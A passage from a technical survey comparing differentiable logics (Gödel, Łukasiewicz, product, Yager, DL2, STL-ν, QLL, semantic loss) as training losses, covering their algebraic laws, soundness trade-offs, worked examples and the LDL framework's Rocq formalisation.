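A further requirement, cut elimination, singles out QLL's formula. Cut elimination is the theorem that any proof can be rewritten without intermediate lemmas. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, develop the proof theory of QLL and score its linear "and" by multiplication. For cut elimination to hold, multiplication must distribute over the other connectives. They conclude that those connectives must be p-sums, (a^p + b^p)^(1/p), or the matching version with negative exponents. Taking logarithms converts their scale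 into truth scores, turning multiplication into addition and the p-sums into log-sum-exp.

Aczél's theorem shows why no other connectives fit. On the scale of truth scores, distributivity means that adding a constant c to both clauses adds c to the conjunction. Because the function f is unique up to a constant factor, this condition requires f(a + c) = k(c)·f(a) for some factor k(c), and only exponentials satisfy that equation. A negative exponent gives QLL's "and", and a positive one gives its "or".

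Scale invariance instead requires f to be a power of the violation for scores below 0, so the conjunction is −(|a|^r + |b|^r)^(1/r), which is DL2's sum at r = 1. No function is both an exponential and a power, so QLL can't become scale-invariant without losing either its distributive law or its gradient for every clause. The minimum satisfies both scale invariance and the distributive law only because it isn't strictly increasing.

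An engineer can keep idempotence by weakening associativity instead. Andrei Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo each characterised the resulting conjunctions in 1930. They required a continuous, symmetric, strictly increasing and idempotent function whose value stays the same when each score in a group is replaced by the group's joint score. The only such functions are the quasi-arithmetic means, which apply a continuous, strictly monotone function f to each score aᵢ, average the results and then apply f⁻¹. The arithmetic mean and, for positive scores, the geometric mean are examples.

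These means are monotone and shadow-lifting, but they are unsound for signed scores because a mean of unequal numbers always exceeds the lowest. For example, with f(a) = e^(−p·a), the mean is QLL's "and" plus log(n)/p. At p = 5, clauses scoring −0.1 and +0.5 have a mean of about +0.029, although the first is false. Clipped scores avoid this problem. The average of DL2's violations is 0 only if every violation is 0, so DL2 remains sound when its sum is divided by the number of clauses.

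### Soundness, idempotence and smoothness at zero

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no conjunction can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. They call a conjunction sound if its score is at least 0 exactly when every clause holds, so their definition of soundness includes completeness.

As noted in the discussion of shadow-lifting, a sound and continuous conjunction must have A(0, b) = 0 for b > 0, because its score has to turn negative as soon as the first clause's score does.

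This holds for every positive b, so A stays at 0 as b rises from 0. If A has a derivative at the point where both clauses are 0, its slope there with respect to the second clause is therefore 0. Swapping the clauses gives the same result for the first. Raising both clauses from 0 to a small ε should then change the score by much less than ε. But idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, so the two slopes would have to add up to 1, not 0.

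The minimum and STL-ν are sound and idempotent, but they have a kink where all clauses are 0. Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore require only weak smoothness, which allows kinks where two or more clauses share the lowest score. QLL is smooth everywhere but isn't idempotent.

The equation A(0, b) = 0 also makes the conjunction flat in b, so a continuous conjunction of signed scores can't both be strictly increasing and always have the right sign. QLL's "and" is strictly increasing, so it must sometimes get the sign wrong. As calculated earlier, it errs on the safe side, giving some true conjunctions a negative score.

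### Why STL-ν is not monotone

Varnai and Dimarogonas show that the decline in STL-ν's score after its peak follows from their criteria. The proof depends on soundness, weak smoothness, min-max boundedness, scale invariance and shadow-lifting. They also list idempotence and commutativity, but min-max boundedness implies idempotence, because the lowest and highest of several equal scores are the same. Commutativity only extends the result to the other clauses.

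For two clauses, the proof has four steps:

1. With one clause at 0 and the other at a positive score, the conjunction scores 0, as shown above.
2. At such a point, the slope with respect to the clause at 0 is exactly 1. If that clause has a slightly negative score a, the conjunction lies between a and 0, so its ratio to a is at most 1. If a is slightly positive, the conjunction is at least a, so the ratio is at least 1. Weak smoothness requires the two ratios to have the same limit.
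3. Now hold one clause at −1 and let the other have a large score t. Scale invariance gives A(−1, t) = t·A(−1/t, 1). As t grows, −1/t approaches 0, and by step 2 the ratio of A(−1/t, 1) to −1/t approaches 1. So A(−1, t) approaches −1.
4. At t = −1, the score is also −1, by idempotence. Shadow-lifting makes it rise above −1 as t increases from there, so it has to fall again to approach −1.

STL-ν satisfies all these criteria, so it can't be monotone. The table shows its behaviour at ν = 3 with one clause fixed at −1. The slope is the rate at which the conjunction's score changes as the other clause improves.

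| Other clause | Score of the conjunction | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −0.8 | −0.936 | 0.166 |
| −0.6 | −0.924 | −0.021 |
| −0.2 | −0.954 | −0.089 |
| +1 | −0.998 | −0.006 |

Moving the other clause from −0.6 to +1 makes a false clause true, yet the conjunction's score drops from −0.924 to −0.998.

With d for the other clause's relative distance from the lowest score and w = e^(ν·d), the slope for a false two-clause conjunction is

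w·(e^d·(1 + ν + w) − ν) / (1 + w)².

It is negative whenever e^d·(1 + ν + w) is less than ν. Varnai and Dimarogonas print a version that omits a term and is always positive for two clauses, so a reader who relies on it will miss the effect.

The harm from the negative slope depends on whether the lowest clause can improve. Suppose the clauses have scores of −1 and −0.2 and training can change both independently. One gradient step raises the lower score by about eleven times as much as it lowers the other. The gap therefore shrinks, and once it is about 37% of the size of the lowest score, both slopes are positive, so the higher score falls only slightly before it starts to rise.

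But if the first clause is stuck at −1, perhaps because the training data contradict it, gradient steps on the logical loss alone lower the second clause, even from +1, until it reaches about −0.63. The conjunction scores highest there, although the network breaks both rules. The slope at +1 is only −0.006, so the cross-entropy could easily outweigh the logical loss there.

A larger ν reduces the problem. With the first clause at −1, the peak exceeds the minimum by about 0.172 at ν = 1, 0.077 at ν = 3 and 0.026 at ν = 10. But a larger ν also reduces the benefit of shadow-lifting by the same amount, because the conjunction later loses everything it gained. Varnai and Dimarogonas see some merit in rewarding small improvements more than very large ones. They suspect that the arithmetic-geometric mean did poorly in their experiment because it rewarded improvements too much.

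An engineer who wants monotonicity has to drop one of the other criteria. Dropping any one is enough, as these monotone, commutative conjunctions of two clauses show.

| Conjunction of a and b | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | soundness |
| min(a, b) | shadow-lifting |
| a + b − √(a² + b²) | idempotence and boundedness |
| √(a·b) if both are at least 0; otherwise the average of min(a, 0) and min(b, 0) | weak smoothness |
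| m + c·(1 − e^(−g/(2c))), where m is the lower score, g is the gap between the scores and c = m²/(2 + 2·\|m\|); 0 if m = 0 | scale invariance |

The third row drops two criteria because they are equivalent for a monotone conjunction. If the lowest score is m and the highest is M, the result lies between A(m, m) and A(M, M) by monotonicity, and these are equal to m and M by idempotence.

The last two rows are examples built for this purpose, not established translations. The last one rises steadily from −1 to −0.75 as the second clause improves from −1 and the first stays at −1. Its c isn't proportional to the scores, so the engineer has to choose a unit for them, as with QLL.

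Varnai and Dimarogonas mark the minimum as failing weak smoothness as well as shadow-lifting. But it satisfies their definition of weak smoothness, because near any point with a unique lowest clause, the minimum equals that clause. The minimum therefore meets all their criteria except shadow-lifting, and it is also monotone.

### What each family gives up

| Family | What it gives up | Practical effect |
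|---|---|---|
| Gödel, minimum | shadow-lifting | only the lowest clause gets a gradient |
| Łukasiewicz, Yager | idempotence, and shadow-lifting at low scores | no clause gets a gradient when the conjunction scores 0 |
| Product | idempotence | repeating a partly true clause lowers the score |
| DL2 | idempotence | repeating a violated clause counts it twice |
| STL-ν | associativity and monotonicity | grouping matters, and improving a clause can lower the score |
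| QLL | idempotence, scale invariance and completeness of "and" | the unit matters, and some true conjunctions have a positive loss |

How much the loss of idempotence matters depends on the specification. According to Affeldt and colleagues, the reason to keep idempotence is that duplicated clauses shouldn't greatly affect training. But they consider DL2, which is not idempotent, a potentially ideal choice if the specification language avoids negation and deliberately treats "p" and "p and p" as different statements.

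The parameters ν, r and p let an engineer move a logic towards the minimum. Affeldt and colleagues describe ν as a switch between the discrete and continuous worlds. They note that STL-ν at finite ν and its limit at infinite ν together cover every property in their comparison except negation defined through implication. No single value of ν covers them all, because STL-ν is shadow-lifting only at finite ν and associative only at infinite ν.

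The parameters r in Yager logic and p in QLL work alike. Capucci and colleagues note that QLL's p-sums are Yager's "or" without the cut-off at 1. Both conjunctions also give each clause a measure of falsity, 1 − a in Yager logic and e^(−a) in QLL, and combine these measures with a p-sum. Yager's measure can't exceed 1, so the sum needs a cut-off, which destroys shadow-lifting. QLL needs no cut-off because its measure has no upper limit.

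In both logics, repeating a clause multiplies its falsity by 2^(1/r) or 2^(1/p), unless Yager's cut-off applies. Idempotence requires a factor of exactly 1, but the factor is 2 at a parameter value of 1, about 1.15 at 5, 1.07 at 10 and 1.007 at 100.

Capucci and colleagues also show that QLL has the same soft algebraic structure at every finite p, since multiplying all scores by a constant converts one finite p into another. The structure changes only at infinite p, where it becomes hard. Raising p from 1 to 10 therefore reduces the numerical errors, but no additional logical law holds exactly. Similarly, Yager logic has the same structure as Łukasiewicz logic at every finite r and becomes Gödel logic only as r goes to infinity.

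## Which laws of classical logic survive the translation?

In classical logic, "p" and "p and p" are equivalent, but they get different scores in both DL2 and product logic. If p is violated by 0.4, "p" scores −0.4 in DL2 and "p and p" scores −0.8. If p scores 0.6 in product logic, "p and p" scores 0.36. These equivalent specifications therefore give different losses, so gradient descent can produce different networks.

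Engineers can easily repeat clauses by accident. Suppose an engineer combines two rules for the clothing classifier. The first requires the correct label to score higher than every other label, and the second requires the correct label for any clothing item to score higher than all three footwear labels. For a photograph of a shirt, the second rule adds nothing because the first already contains its three clauses, but DL2 counts those clauses twice.

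Rescaling the loss doesn't undo the effect of repeating a clause. In the running example with margins of −0.1 and −0.4, the DL2 score has slopes of 2, −1 and −1 in the logits of "4", "7" and "9". Writing the 7-clause twice changes them to 3, −2 and −1, so the gradient points in a different direction. Product logic has the same problem, since repeating a clause always doubles its slope relative to those of the other clauses.

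STL-ν is idempotent, so "p and p" scores the same as "p", but repeating a clause in a longer conjunction still changes the score because the clause gets a larger share of the weighted average. With ν = 3, margins of −0.1 and −0.4 score −0.380, and repeating the −0.4 clause changes the score to −0.389. In QLL at p = 1, the same repetition raises that clause's share of the gradient from 57% to 73%. Only the minimum is completely unaffected by repeated clauses.

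Equivalent formulas can get different scores or, more seriously, one can count as true and the other as false. The second problem never occurs in DL2, because a formula scores 0 exactly when it is true. Every law of classical logic therefore holds in DL2 for true formulas. Only the scores of false formulas depend on the wording, but training mostly takes place on false formulas.

### Residuated lattices

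Logicians compare logics by listing the equations that their operations satisfy. For fuzzy logics, the standard list describes a residuated lattice, which has three parts:

- An order on the scores, with the minimum as one "and" and the maximum as one "or". Both are commutative and associative, and they absorb each other, so "p and (p or q)" equals p, and so does "p or (p and q)".
- A second "and", which is commutative and associative and has "true" as its identity element.
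- An implication matched to the second "and". The second "and" of a and b is at most c exactly when b is at most the score of "if a then c".

Affeldt and colleagues also require the minimum to distribute over the maximum, which always holds for numbers.

Absorption makes the minimum and maximum idempotent. It lets us replace the second p in "p or p" with "p and (p or p)", giving "p or (p and (p or p))", which absorption reduces to p. The list has no absorption law for the second "and", so repeating p under it may change the value.

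Affeldt and colleagues proved in Rocq that Gödel, Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logic, DL2 and the minimum limit of STL-ν are residuated lattices. STL-ν at finite ν isn't one because its "and" isn't associative, and it can't be associative while being both idempotent and shadow-lifting.

The lattice result for DL2 applies to a version that Affeldt and colleagues extended with a minimum, a maximum and an implication. These additions and DL2's sum form the lattice, which does not include the product "or" that engineers train with. Flinkow and colleagues assess DL2 without the additions, which is why they list it as lacking both an implication and good algebraic properties.

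### The laws one by one

The next table uses the "and" and "or" that Flinkow and colleagues use in training. The fuzzy logics use 1 − a for "not", and DL2 rewrites negations. For "if … then", the fuzzy logics, DL2 and the minimum use the matched implication, while STL-ν and QLL subtract the premise's score from the conclusion's. A formula with a signed score counts as true if the score is at least 0.

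| Law | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product | Yager, r > 1 | DL2 | STL-ν | Minimum | QLL, finite p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no, off by log(2)/p |
| Associativity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "and" distributes over "or" | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| De Morgan | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
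| Double negation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Excluded middle | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraposition | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Modus ponens | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | verdict only | yes | yes, with the sum as "and" |

Software often uses distributivity to rewrite formulas into a standard form, such as an "or" of "and"s, turning "p and (q or r)" into "(p and q) or (p and r)". If all three atoms score 0.5, Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.5 before the rewrite and 0 after. In DL2, atoms that are all violated by 0.4 give −0.56 before and −0.64 after. In QLL at p = 1, three atoms that all hold with a margin of 0.2 give −0.205 before and +0.2 after, so the rewrite changes the verdict from violated to satisfied.

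Using the maximum for "or" restores distributivity. Any monotone "and" distributes over the maximum, because the maximum selects one of the two disjuncts and a monotone "and" preserves their order. However, only the disjunct with the larger value then receives gradient.

The law of excluded middle states that "p or not p" is always true. For an atom that scores 0.5, "p or not p" scores 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.707 in Yager logic with r = 2, 0.75 in product logic and 1 in Łukasiewicz logic. The law holds in Łukasiewicz logic for the same reason that the logic is unsound: two disjuncts that score 0.5 give an "or" that scores 1. Whenever "not" is 1 − a, the negation of an atom at 0.5 also scores 0.5, so the law requires their "or" to score 1. A fuzzy logic that scores "not" as 1 − a and some false atom as 0.5 therefore cannot both satisfy the law and be sound.

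### Negation

DL2 has no "not" for compound formulas because its clipped scores don't contain enough information to compute one. For example, "3 ≤ 5" and "3 ≤ 4" both score 0, but their negations, "3 > 5" and "3 > 4", score −2 and −1. The rewriting produces the right scores because it uses the original comparison, where the margin is still available.

The implication that Affeldt and colleagues add doesn't provide a useful negation either. If "not p" is defined as "p implies false", and "false" has score −∞, then "not p" has score −∞ whenever p has a finite score, whether p is true or false.

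Pushing negations down to the atoms preserves De Morgan's laws and double negation, because it turns both sides of each law into the same formula before scoring. It also turns each "and" under a "not" into an "or", so DL2 multiplies the violations instead of adding them. For example, "not (x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 3)" becomes "x > 3 or y > 3". At x = 1 and y = 2.9, the violations are 2 and 0.1, and the score is −0.2. Raising y improves the score 20 times as fast as raising x, so training concentrates on y, which is already almost large enough.

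Gödel and product logic require a choice between the two versions of "not" described earlier. The version that matches the implication, "p implies false", is abrupt and breaks double negation. The simpler 1 − a satisfies double negation but does not match the implication.

In Yager logic, each version of negation breaks a different law. Take r = 2 and two clauses, p and q, that each score 0.8. With 1 − a as the negation, "not (p and q)" and "not p or not q" both score 0.283, so De Morgan's law holds. With the matched negation, 1 − (1 − (1 − a)^r)^(1/r), they score 0.041 and 0.029, so it fails. But the matched negation satisfies contraposition, and 1 − a doesn't.

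Affeldt and colleagues report a machine-checked proof that Yager logic satisfies De Morgan's laws with the matched "not", so the "or" in their code presumably differs from the one they print. An "or" that does fit is

1 − max((1 − a)^r + (1 − b)^r − 1, 0)^(1/r).

It equals the printed "or" only at r = 1.

In STL-ν and QLL, De Morgan's laws and double negation hold exactly for every value of ν and p, because both logics define "not" and "or" by reversing signs.

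### Implication

An implication can be built in two ways. One is to derive it from the strong conjunction (the t-norm), as in a residuated lattice. The other is to define "if p then q" as "not p or q", as in classical logic. The two implications are the same in Łukasiewicz logic but differ in Gödel and product logic.

The matched implication guarantees a numerical form of modus ponens, the rule that p and "if p then q" together give q. The "and" of the two scores is never higher than the score of q. If the premise and the implication both score 0.9, then q scores at least 0.9 in Gödel logic, 0.81 in product logic and 0.8 in Łukasiewicz logic. In product and Łukasiewicz logic, the guarantee weakens as implications are chained. After ten implications that each score 0.9, starting from a premise that also scores 0.9, the last conclusion scores at least 0.9 in Gödel logic and 0.31 in product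 logic, but it can score 0 in Łukasiewicz logic.

The operators' slopes matter more for training. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen show that the choice of operators determines which inferences the gradient corresponds to. They compare two slopes of the implication. The first is the rate at which its score rises as the conclusion becomes truer, which corresponds to modus ponens. The second is the rate at which its score rises as the premise becomes falser, which corresponds to modus tollens, the rule that concludes "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q".

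Suppose a network has one output for "sneaker" and one for "footwear", and the rule is "if sneaker then footwear". The table gives the score, the conclusion's slope and the premise's slope, in that order, for two photographs. The network outputs 0.9 for "sneaker" and 0.2 for "footwear" on the first photograph, and 0.1 and 0.2 on the second.

| Implication | Score for premise a and conclusion b | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
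|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, matched | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.2; 1; 0 | 1; 0; 0 |
| Product, matched (Goguen) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | 0.222; 1.11; 0.247 | 1; 0; 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + b, 1) | 0.3; 1; 1 | 1; 0; 0 |
| Gödel, "not p or q" (Kleene-Dienes) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.2; 1; 0 | 0.9; 0; 1 |
| Product, "not p or q" (Reichenbach) | 1 − a + a·b | 0.28; 0.9; 0.8 | 0.92; 0.1; 0.8 |

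Gödel's matched implication never sends gradient to the premise, so training can only raise the score of "footwear" and never lower the score of "sneaker". All the matched implications have zero gradient once the premise scores no higher than the conclusion. The Reichenbach implication behaves most like reasoning, because the conclusion's slope equals the truth of the premise and the size of the premise's slope equals the falsity of the conclusion. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, also find that only this implication closely follows both modus ponens and modus tollens.

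A rule and its contrapositive are interchangeable only if contraposition survives the translation. In classical logic, "if sneaker then footwear" is equivalent to "if not footwear then not sneaker". But under Gödel's matched implication, the original rule raises "footwear" in the first photograph, while the contrapositive lowers "sneaker". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken et al., 2020) proves that if an implication gives a rule and its contrapositive the same score, it also gives them the same gradients. Every implication of the form "not p or q" has this property.

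The Reichenbach implication has useful gradients but a weaker guarantee. If the premise scores 0.5 and the conclusion 0, the implication scores 0.5. The product of premise and implication is then 0.25, above the conclusion's 0, so modus ponens fails as an inequality even though the gradient follows that rule. Van Krieken reports in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) that good training required combining operators from different fuzzy logics. Combining them gives up the lattice's match between "and" and "if … then".

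Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan also test ten classical tautologies, formulas that are true whether their parts are true or false. They average each formula's score over all possible scores of its parts. A logic that kept all these laws would average 1. Łukasiewicz logic averages 0.93, product logic with the Reichenbach implication averages 0.78, and Gödel logic averages 0.60.

Łukasiewicz logic averages below 1 on only three of the tautologies, all of which equate a repeated clause with a single one. The Reichenbach implication averages 0.70 on "p if and only if not not p" because it scores "if p then p" as 1 − a + a², where a is the truth value of p. This is 0.75 at a = 0.5. Double negation doesn't lower the score, since 1 − (1 − a) is exactly a.

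Gödel logic's low average comes from how its implication treats equal scores. Its ten figures match a calculation in which an implication scores 1 only if the premise scores strictly less than the conclusion, so "if p then p" scores only as much as p. The matched implication of Affeldt and colleagues also gives 1 when the two scores are equal. With it, eight of the ten tautologies would average 1, and Gödel logic's overall average would be 0.95, above that of Łukasiewicz logic.

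The signed logics have a different difficulty. QLL scores "if p then q" as the score of q minus the score of p. The slopes are always 1 and −1, so the gradient never vanishes. But if the premise holds by 5 and the conclusion by 3, the implication scores −2 although both parts are true. Flinkow and colleagues define an implication as true when its conclusion scores at least as high as its premise, and their soundness theorem for infinite hardness uses this definition. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a rule with an "if" holds in the classical sense.

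Premises that come from the training labels avoid the problem. Flinkow and colleagues write robustness as "if c is the true class, then …" for every class c. If that premise scores 0 for the true class and −∞ for all the others, the implication returns the conclusion's score for the true class and +∞ for the others. A score of +∞ has no effect on the "and" over all classes.

Adding the matched implication to DL2 makes it unsound. Let p, q and r be false atoms with scores of −1, −3 and −1. "If p then q" is true because its premise is false, but it scores −2. "If (if p then q) then r" then has a premise scoring −2 and a conclusion scoring −1, so it scores 0, which means true. In classical logic it is false, because its premise is true and its conclusion is false. Rewriting each "if p then q" as "not p or q" and pushing the negations down to the atoms keeps DL2 sound.

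### Why numerical truth needs two kinds of "and"

The "and" of classical logic is idempotent and matches the implication. With scores between "false" and "true", only the minimum has both properties. Suppose an "and" is monotone and idempotent and has "true", the highest score, as its identity element. If a ≤ b, then idempotence and monotonicity give a = (a and a) ≤ (a and b) ≤ (a and true) = a. So "a and b" equals a, the lower score.

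A logic with a single "and" must therefore use the minimum and, with it, Gödel's implication, which gives the premise no gradient. Linear logic instead has two kinds of "and", one that measures the worst violation and one that measures the total violation. In the running example, with margins of −0.1 and −0.4, they give −0.4 and −0.5 respectively.

Flinkow and colleagues call the two kinds non-linear and linear. The linear "and" combines independent statements, while the non-linear "and" combines statements that share a context. In the shirt example, the repeated footwear clauses describe the same three facts, so adding them counts each fact twice, and the non-linear "and" fits better. The sum is appropriate when separate violations each need their own repair.

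In QLL, the implication "if a then b" scores b − a and is paired with the sum as its "and". Adding the premise's score to the implication's gives a + (b − a) = b, so modus ponens holds exactly. The classical equivalence of "if p and q, then r" and "if p, then if q then r" also holds only when "and" is the sum. For example, if p, q and r score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, then "if p, then if q then r" scores (0.4 − 0.2) − 0.3 = −0.1. With the sum, "if p and q, then r" also scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, but with the minimum it scores 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, which changes the verdict.

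The fuzzy logics also have both linear and non-linear connectives, and their non-linear "and" is always the minimum. Flinkow and colleagues therefore train with the fuzzy logics' linear connectives, which differ from logic to logic.

### Making equivalent formulas equal by construction

All of the translations so far work on the text of a formula, replacing one connective at a time. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from its meaning instead. They treat each network output as the probability that a variable is true, and they treat the variables as independent. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula is true. To compute this probability, one lists every assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula, multiplies the probabilities of the values in each assignment, and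 adds the products.

The network must predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces on the die. Suppose it gives one face, p, a probability of 0.8 and the opposite face, q, 0.3. Two assignments satisfy the rule: p without q, with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and q without p, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The total is 0.62, so the semantic loss is −log 0.62, about 0.478.

| Way of writing "exactly one" | Product logic | Probability in the semantic loss |
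|---|---|---|
| (not p or not q) and (p or q) | 0.654 | 0.62 |
| (p and not q) or (not p and q) | 0.586 | 0.62 |

Product logic is wrong in both rows because it treats the two brackets as independent, although they share variables. QLL gets this rule right, but only because its errors happen to cancel. If the atoms are log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), QLL at hardness 1 gives both versions the log-odds of 0.62. However, it turns "p and p" at probability 0.8 into 0.667 instead of 0.8.

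Xu and colleagues derive their loss from axioms and prove that it is the only function that satisfies them, up to a constant factor. The main axiom is that if one formula entails another, its loss is at least as high. Equivalent formulas entail each other, so their losses must be equal. The loss therefore satisfies every law in the table that equates two formulas built with "and", "or" and "not".

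They also tried a fuzzy translation of the rule that exactly one of a classifier's ten labels is correct. One way of writing the rule scored 1 for every prediction, and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither could train the network. This can happen in Łukasiewicz logic. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so "at least one label" always scores 1. No two probabilities add up to more than 1, so "not both" always scores 1 for any two labels. Even a network that gives each label a probability of 0.1 satisfies the rule perfectly, although its semantic loss is 0.948.

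The semantic loss is hard to compute because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the assignments that satisfy a formula, a known hard problem called weighted model counting. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ assignments. The die example has one variable for each of the six faces, so it has only 64 assignments, of which 8 satisfy the rule. Xu and colleagues also trained a network to find shortest paths on a four-by-four grid, which has 24 edges and therefore almost 17 million assignments.

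To avoid listing assignments, Xu and colleagues compile the formula into a circuit. The branches of each "or" in the circuit can never be true together, so their probabilities can be added. The branches of each "and" share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The second row of the table already has this form, which is why adding 0.56 and 0.06 gives the right answer. The time to compute the loss and its gradient grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. For "exactly one of n", the circuit reduces the work from order n² to order n, but for some formulas exact compilation is theoretically hard.

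On the grid task, adding the semantic loss raised the share of predictions that formed a valid path from 7.0% to 69.9% and the share that were completely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. The share of edges predicted correctly fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%.

The semantic loss also fits some specifications better than others, because it assumes independent variables that are each true with a known probability. The running example compares logits instead, and its two clauses share the logit of "4". An engineer could assign a probability to each comparison, but the loss would then treat "x ≤ 3" and "x ≤ 5" as independent, although the first implies the second. Equivalent formulas would be guaranteed the same loss only if their equivalence followed from the connectives alone, unless the engineer also wrote every such relation between comparisons into the formula.

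## How can one framework hold all the translations, and what has been machine-checked?

Comparing the laws of seven translations requires writing the same formula in all of them, which their original forms don't allow. DL2 has comparisons between numbers but no general "not". The fuzzy logics have "not" and "if … then", but their atoms are variables with values from 0 to 1, so "x ≤ y" isn't a formula. Varnai and Dimarogonas combine M clauses at once instead of two. None of these languages includes "for every input" as a formula.

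Ślusarz and colleagues designed the Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL) to remove these differences. LDL has a single syntax and a separate interpretation for each logic, so an engineer can write a specification once and choose the logic later.

### The types, and a property written in them

Every LDL expression has a type. The types are Booleans for formulas, real numbers, vectors of length n, indices from 0 to n − 1, and functions from one type to another. Types include the length of a vector and the range of an index, so a type checker can reject, before training starts, an expression that reads the eleventh entry of a ten-entry vector. A network is a variable f with a known number of inputs and outputs, and its type is a function from vectors to vectors.

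Ślusarz and colleagues illustrate the language with ε-δ-robustness. A network is ε-δ-robust around an image x̂ if changing each pixel by at most ε changes each output by at most δ. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, the specification defines a helper function and then uses it twice (v!i is entry i of the vector v):

- bounded(v, u, a): for all i in Index 784, −a ≤ v!i − u!i and v!i − u!i ≤ a
- robust(ε, δ, x̂): for all x in Vec 784, if bounded(x, x̂, ε) then bounded(f(x), f(x̂), δ)

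The example contains a mistake that LDL's typing rules would catch. The helper accepts only vectors of length 784, but the network in the paper's next example has 784 inputs and 10 outputs. The expression "bounded(f(x), f(x̂), δ)" has no type, because the helper would try to read entry 783 of a ten-entry vector. Adding a second helper for vectors of length 10 fixes this.

### What all the logics share

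An expression such as f(x)!0 has no value until something supplies f and x. LDL keeps this information in three contexts:

- The network context assigns an actual function to each network variable, for example a PyTorch model.
- The quantifier context assigns a probability distribution to each variable that ranges over infinitely many values under a "for all" or "there exists".
- The bound context holds the current values of all other variables. Inside "bounded(x, x̂, ε)" it contains the helper function, ε, x̂ and the current x.

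Networks, vectors, lookups, arithmetic and function calls have the same meaning in every logic, given these contexts. The logics differ only in their Boolean part, which consists of the range of scores, the constants "true" and "false", the connectives and the comparisons.

Suppose a perturbation moves the network's first output from 1.0 to 1.4, and δ is 0.3. The shared part evaluates f(x)!0 − f(x̂)!0 to 0.4 in every logic. The comparison 0.4 ≤ 0.3 scores −0.1 in DL2 and STL-ν, and 0.900 in a fuzzy logic with the tanh rule. If the output moves only to 1.2, the comparison holds and the scores are 0, +0.1 and 1, respectively.

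Ślusarz and colleagues also widened the definition of a loss function. Cross-entropy takes a prediction and a label, but the loss for robustness also depends on ε, δ and x̂. Their loss functions take a set of networks separately from all other parameters, and training differentiates only with respect to the networks. A specification can therefore relate two networks, as when a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher".

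### What each logic needed before it fitted

The common syntax contains constructs that some of the logics never had, and Ślusarz and colleagues had to supply their meaning.

| Logic | Missing from the original | Added for LDL |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | a score for "false" | −∞, with all DL2 scores reversed in sign |
| Fuzzy logics | comparisons between real numbers | the tanh rule for "≤" and matching rules for the other comparisons |
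| STL-ν | scores for "true" and "false", comparisons, implication | +∞ and −∞, the signed difference, and "not p or q" |
| All of them | quantifiers over infinitely many values | a minimum or maximum based on a probability distribution |

These additions let them prove soundness for several logics with one argument. They first show that a comparison whose score equals that of "true" really holds, then proceed by induction over the connectives. For a new logic, only the arithmetic facts change. The same separation made it easy to extend Vehicle, a tool that compiles specifications into Python loss functions, because all the logics share the code for the rest of the language.

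A shared text doesn't suit every logic equally well, though. LDL has no separate implication for DL2, so an engineer must rewrite "if bounded(x, x̂, ε) then …" as "not bounded(x, x̂, ε) or …" and push the negation down to the comparisons. The premise then becomes an "or" of 1,568 strict inequalities, two per pixel, and DL2 multiplies their violations. For a pixel that differs from the original by d, the product of the two violations is ε² − d², which is at most ε². With ε = 0.1, the product over all pixels is at most 10^(−1568). The smallest positive number in double precision is about 5·10^(−324), so the computed loss is exactly 0 for every image within the limit, however badly the network behaves. If the pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, ε becomes 25.5 and the product can overflow.

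In practice, training methods avoid this by using the premise to restrict the search for a bad input, so only the conclusion needs a score. Fischer and colleagues already did this in DL2.

STL-ν has a different problem with the helper function, which groups the clauses in pairs, one pair per pixel. The STL-ν conjunction isn't associative, so the result depends on how the engineer wrote the helper. For two pixels with differences 0.05 and 0, and a limit of 0.1, the four clauses score 0.15, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1. With ν = 3, combining them pair by pair gives 0.0527, while combining all four at once gives 0.0547.

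### Formulas that can't be written down

Affeldt and colleagues formalized the core of LDL in Rocq in 2024, using the Mathematical Components libraries for algebra and analysis, then rebuilt and extended it in 2026. Both versions leave out the quantifiers and the parts of LDL for defining functions and naming expressions. The 2026 version adds functions with two arguments, which are needed even to express the distance between two vectors.

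All the logics share a single syntax, but DL2 has no "not", so the framework uses types to handle formulas such as "not p". In the 2026 version, a formula's type carries four flags for what the logic defines: one for "not", one for implication, one for the second "and" with its "or", and one for the minimum with the maximum. The fuzzy logics have all four on. STL-ν has only two on, the flag for "not" and the flag for the minimum and maximum, which it uses for its own "and" and "or".

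The rule that builds "not p" accepts p only if the "not" flag in p's type is on. The flag is off in DL2, so Rocq rejects "not p" as a type error. With this approach, called intrinsic typing, the interpretation function never has to assign an arbitrary value to an ill-formed formula, and a theorem about "all formulas of this type" covers exactly the intended fragment. Similarly, an index into a vector of length n has the type of natural numbers below n.

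The DL2 type printed in the 2026 paper also disables minimum and maximum, although the lattice theorem for DL2 needs both. The theorem therefore covers formulas that an engineer cannot write with that type.

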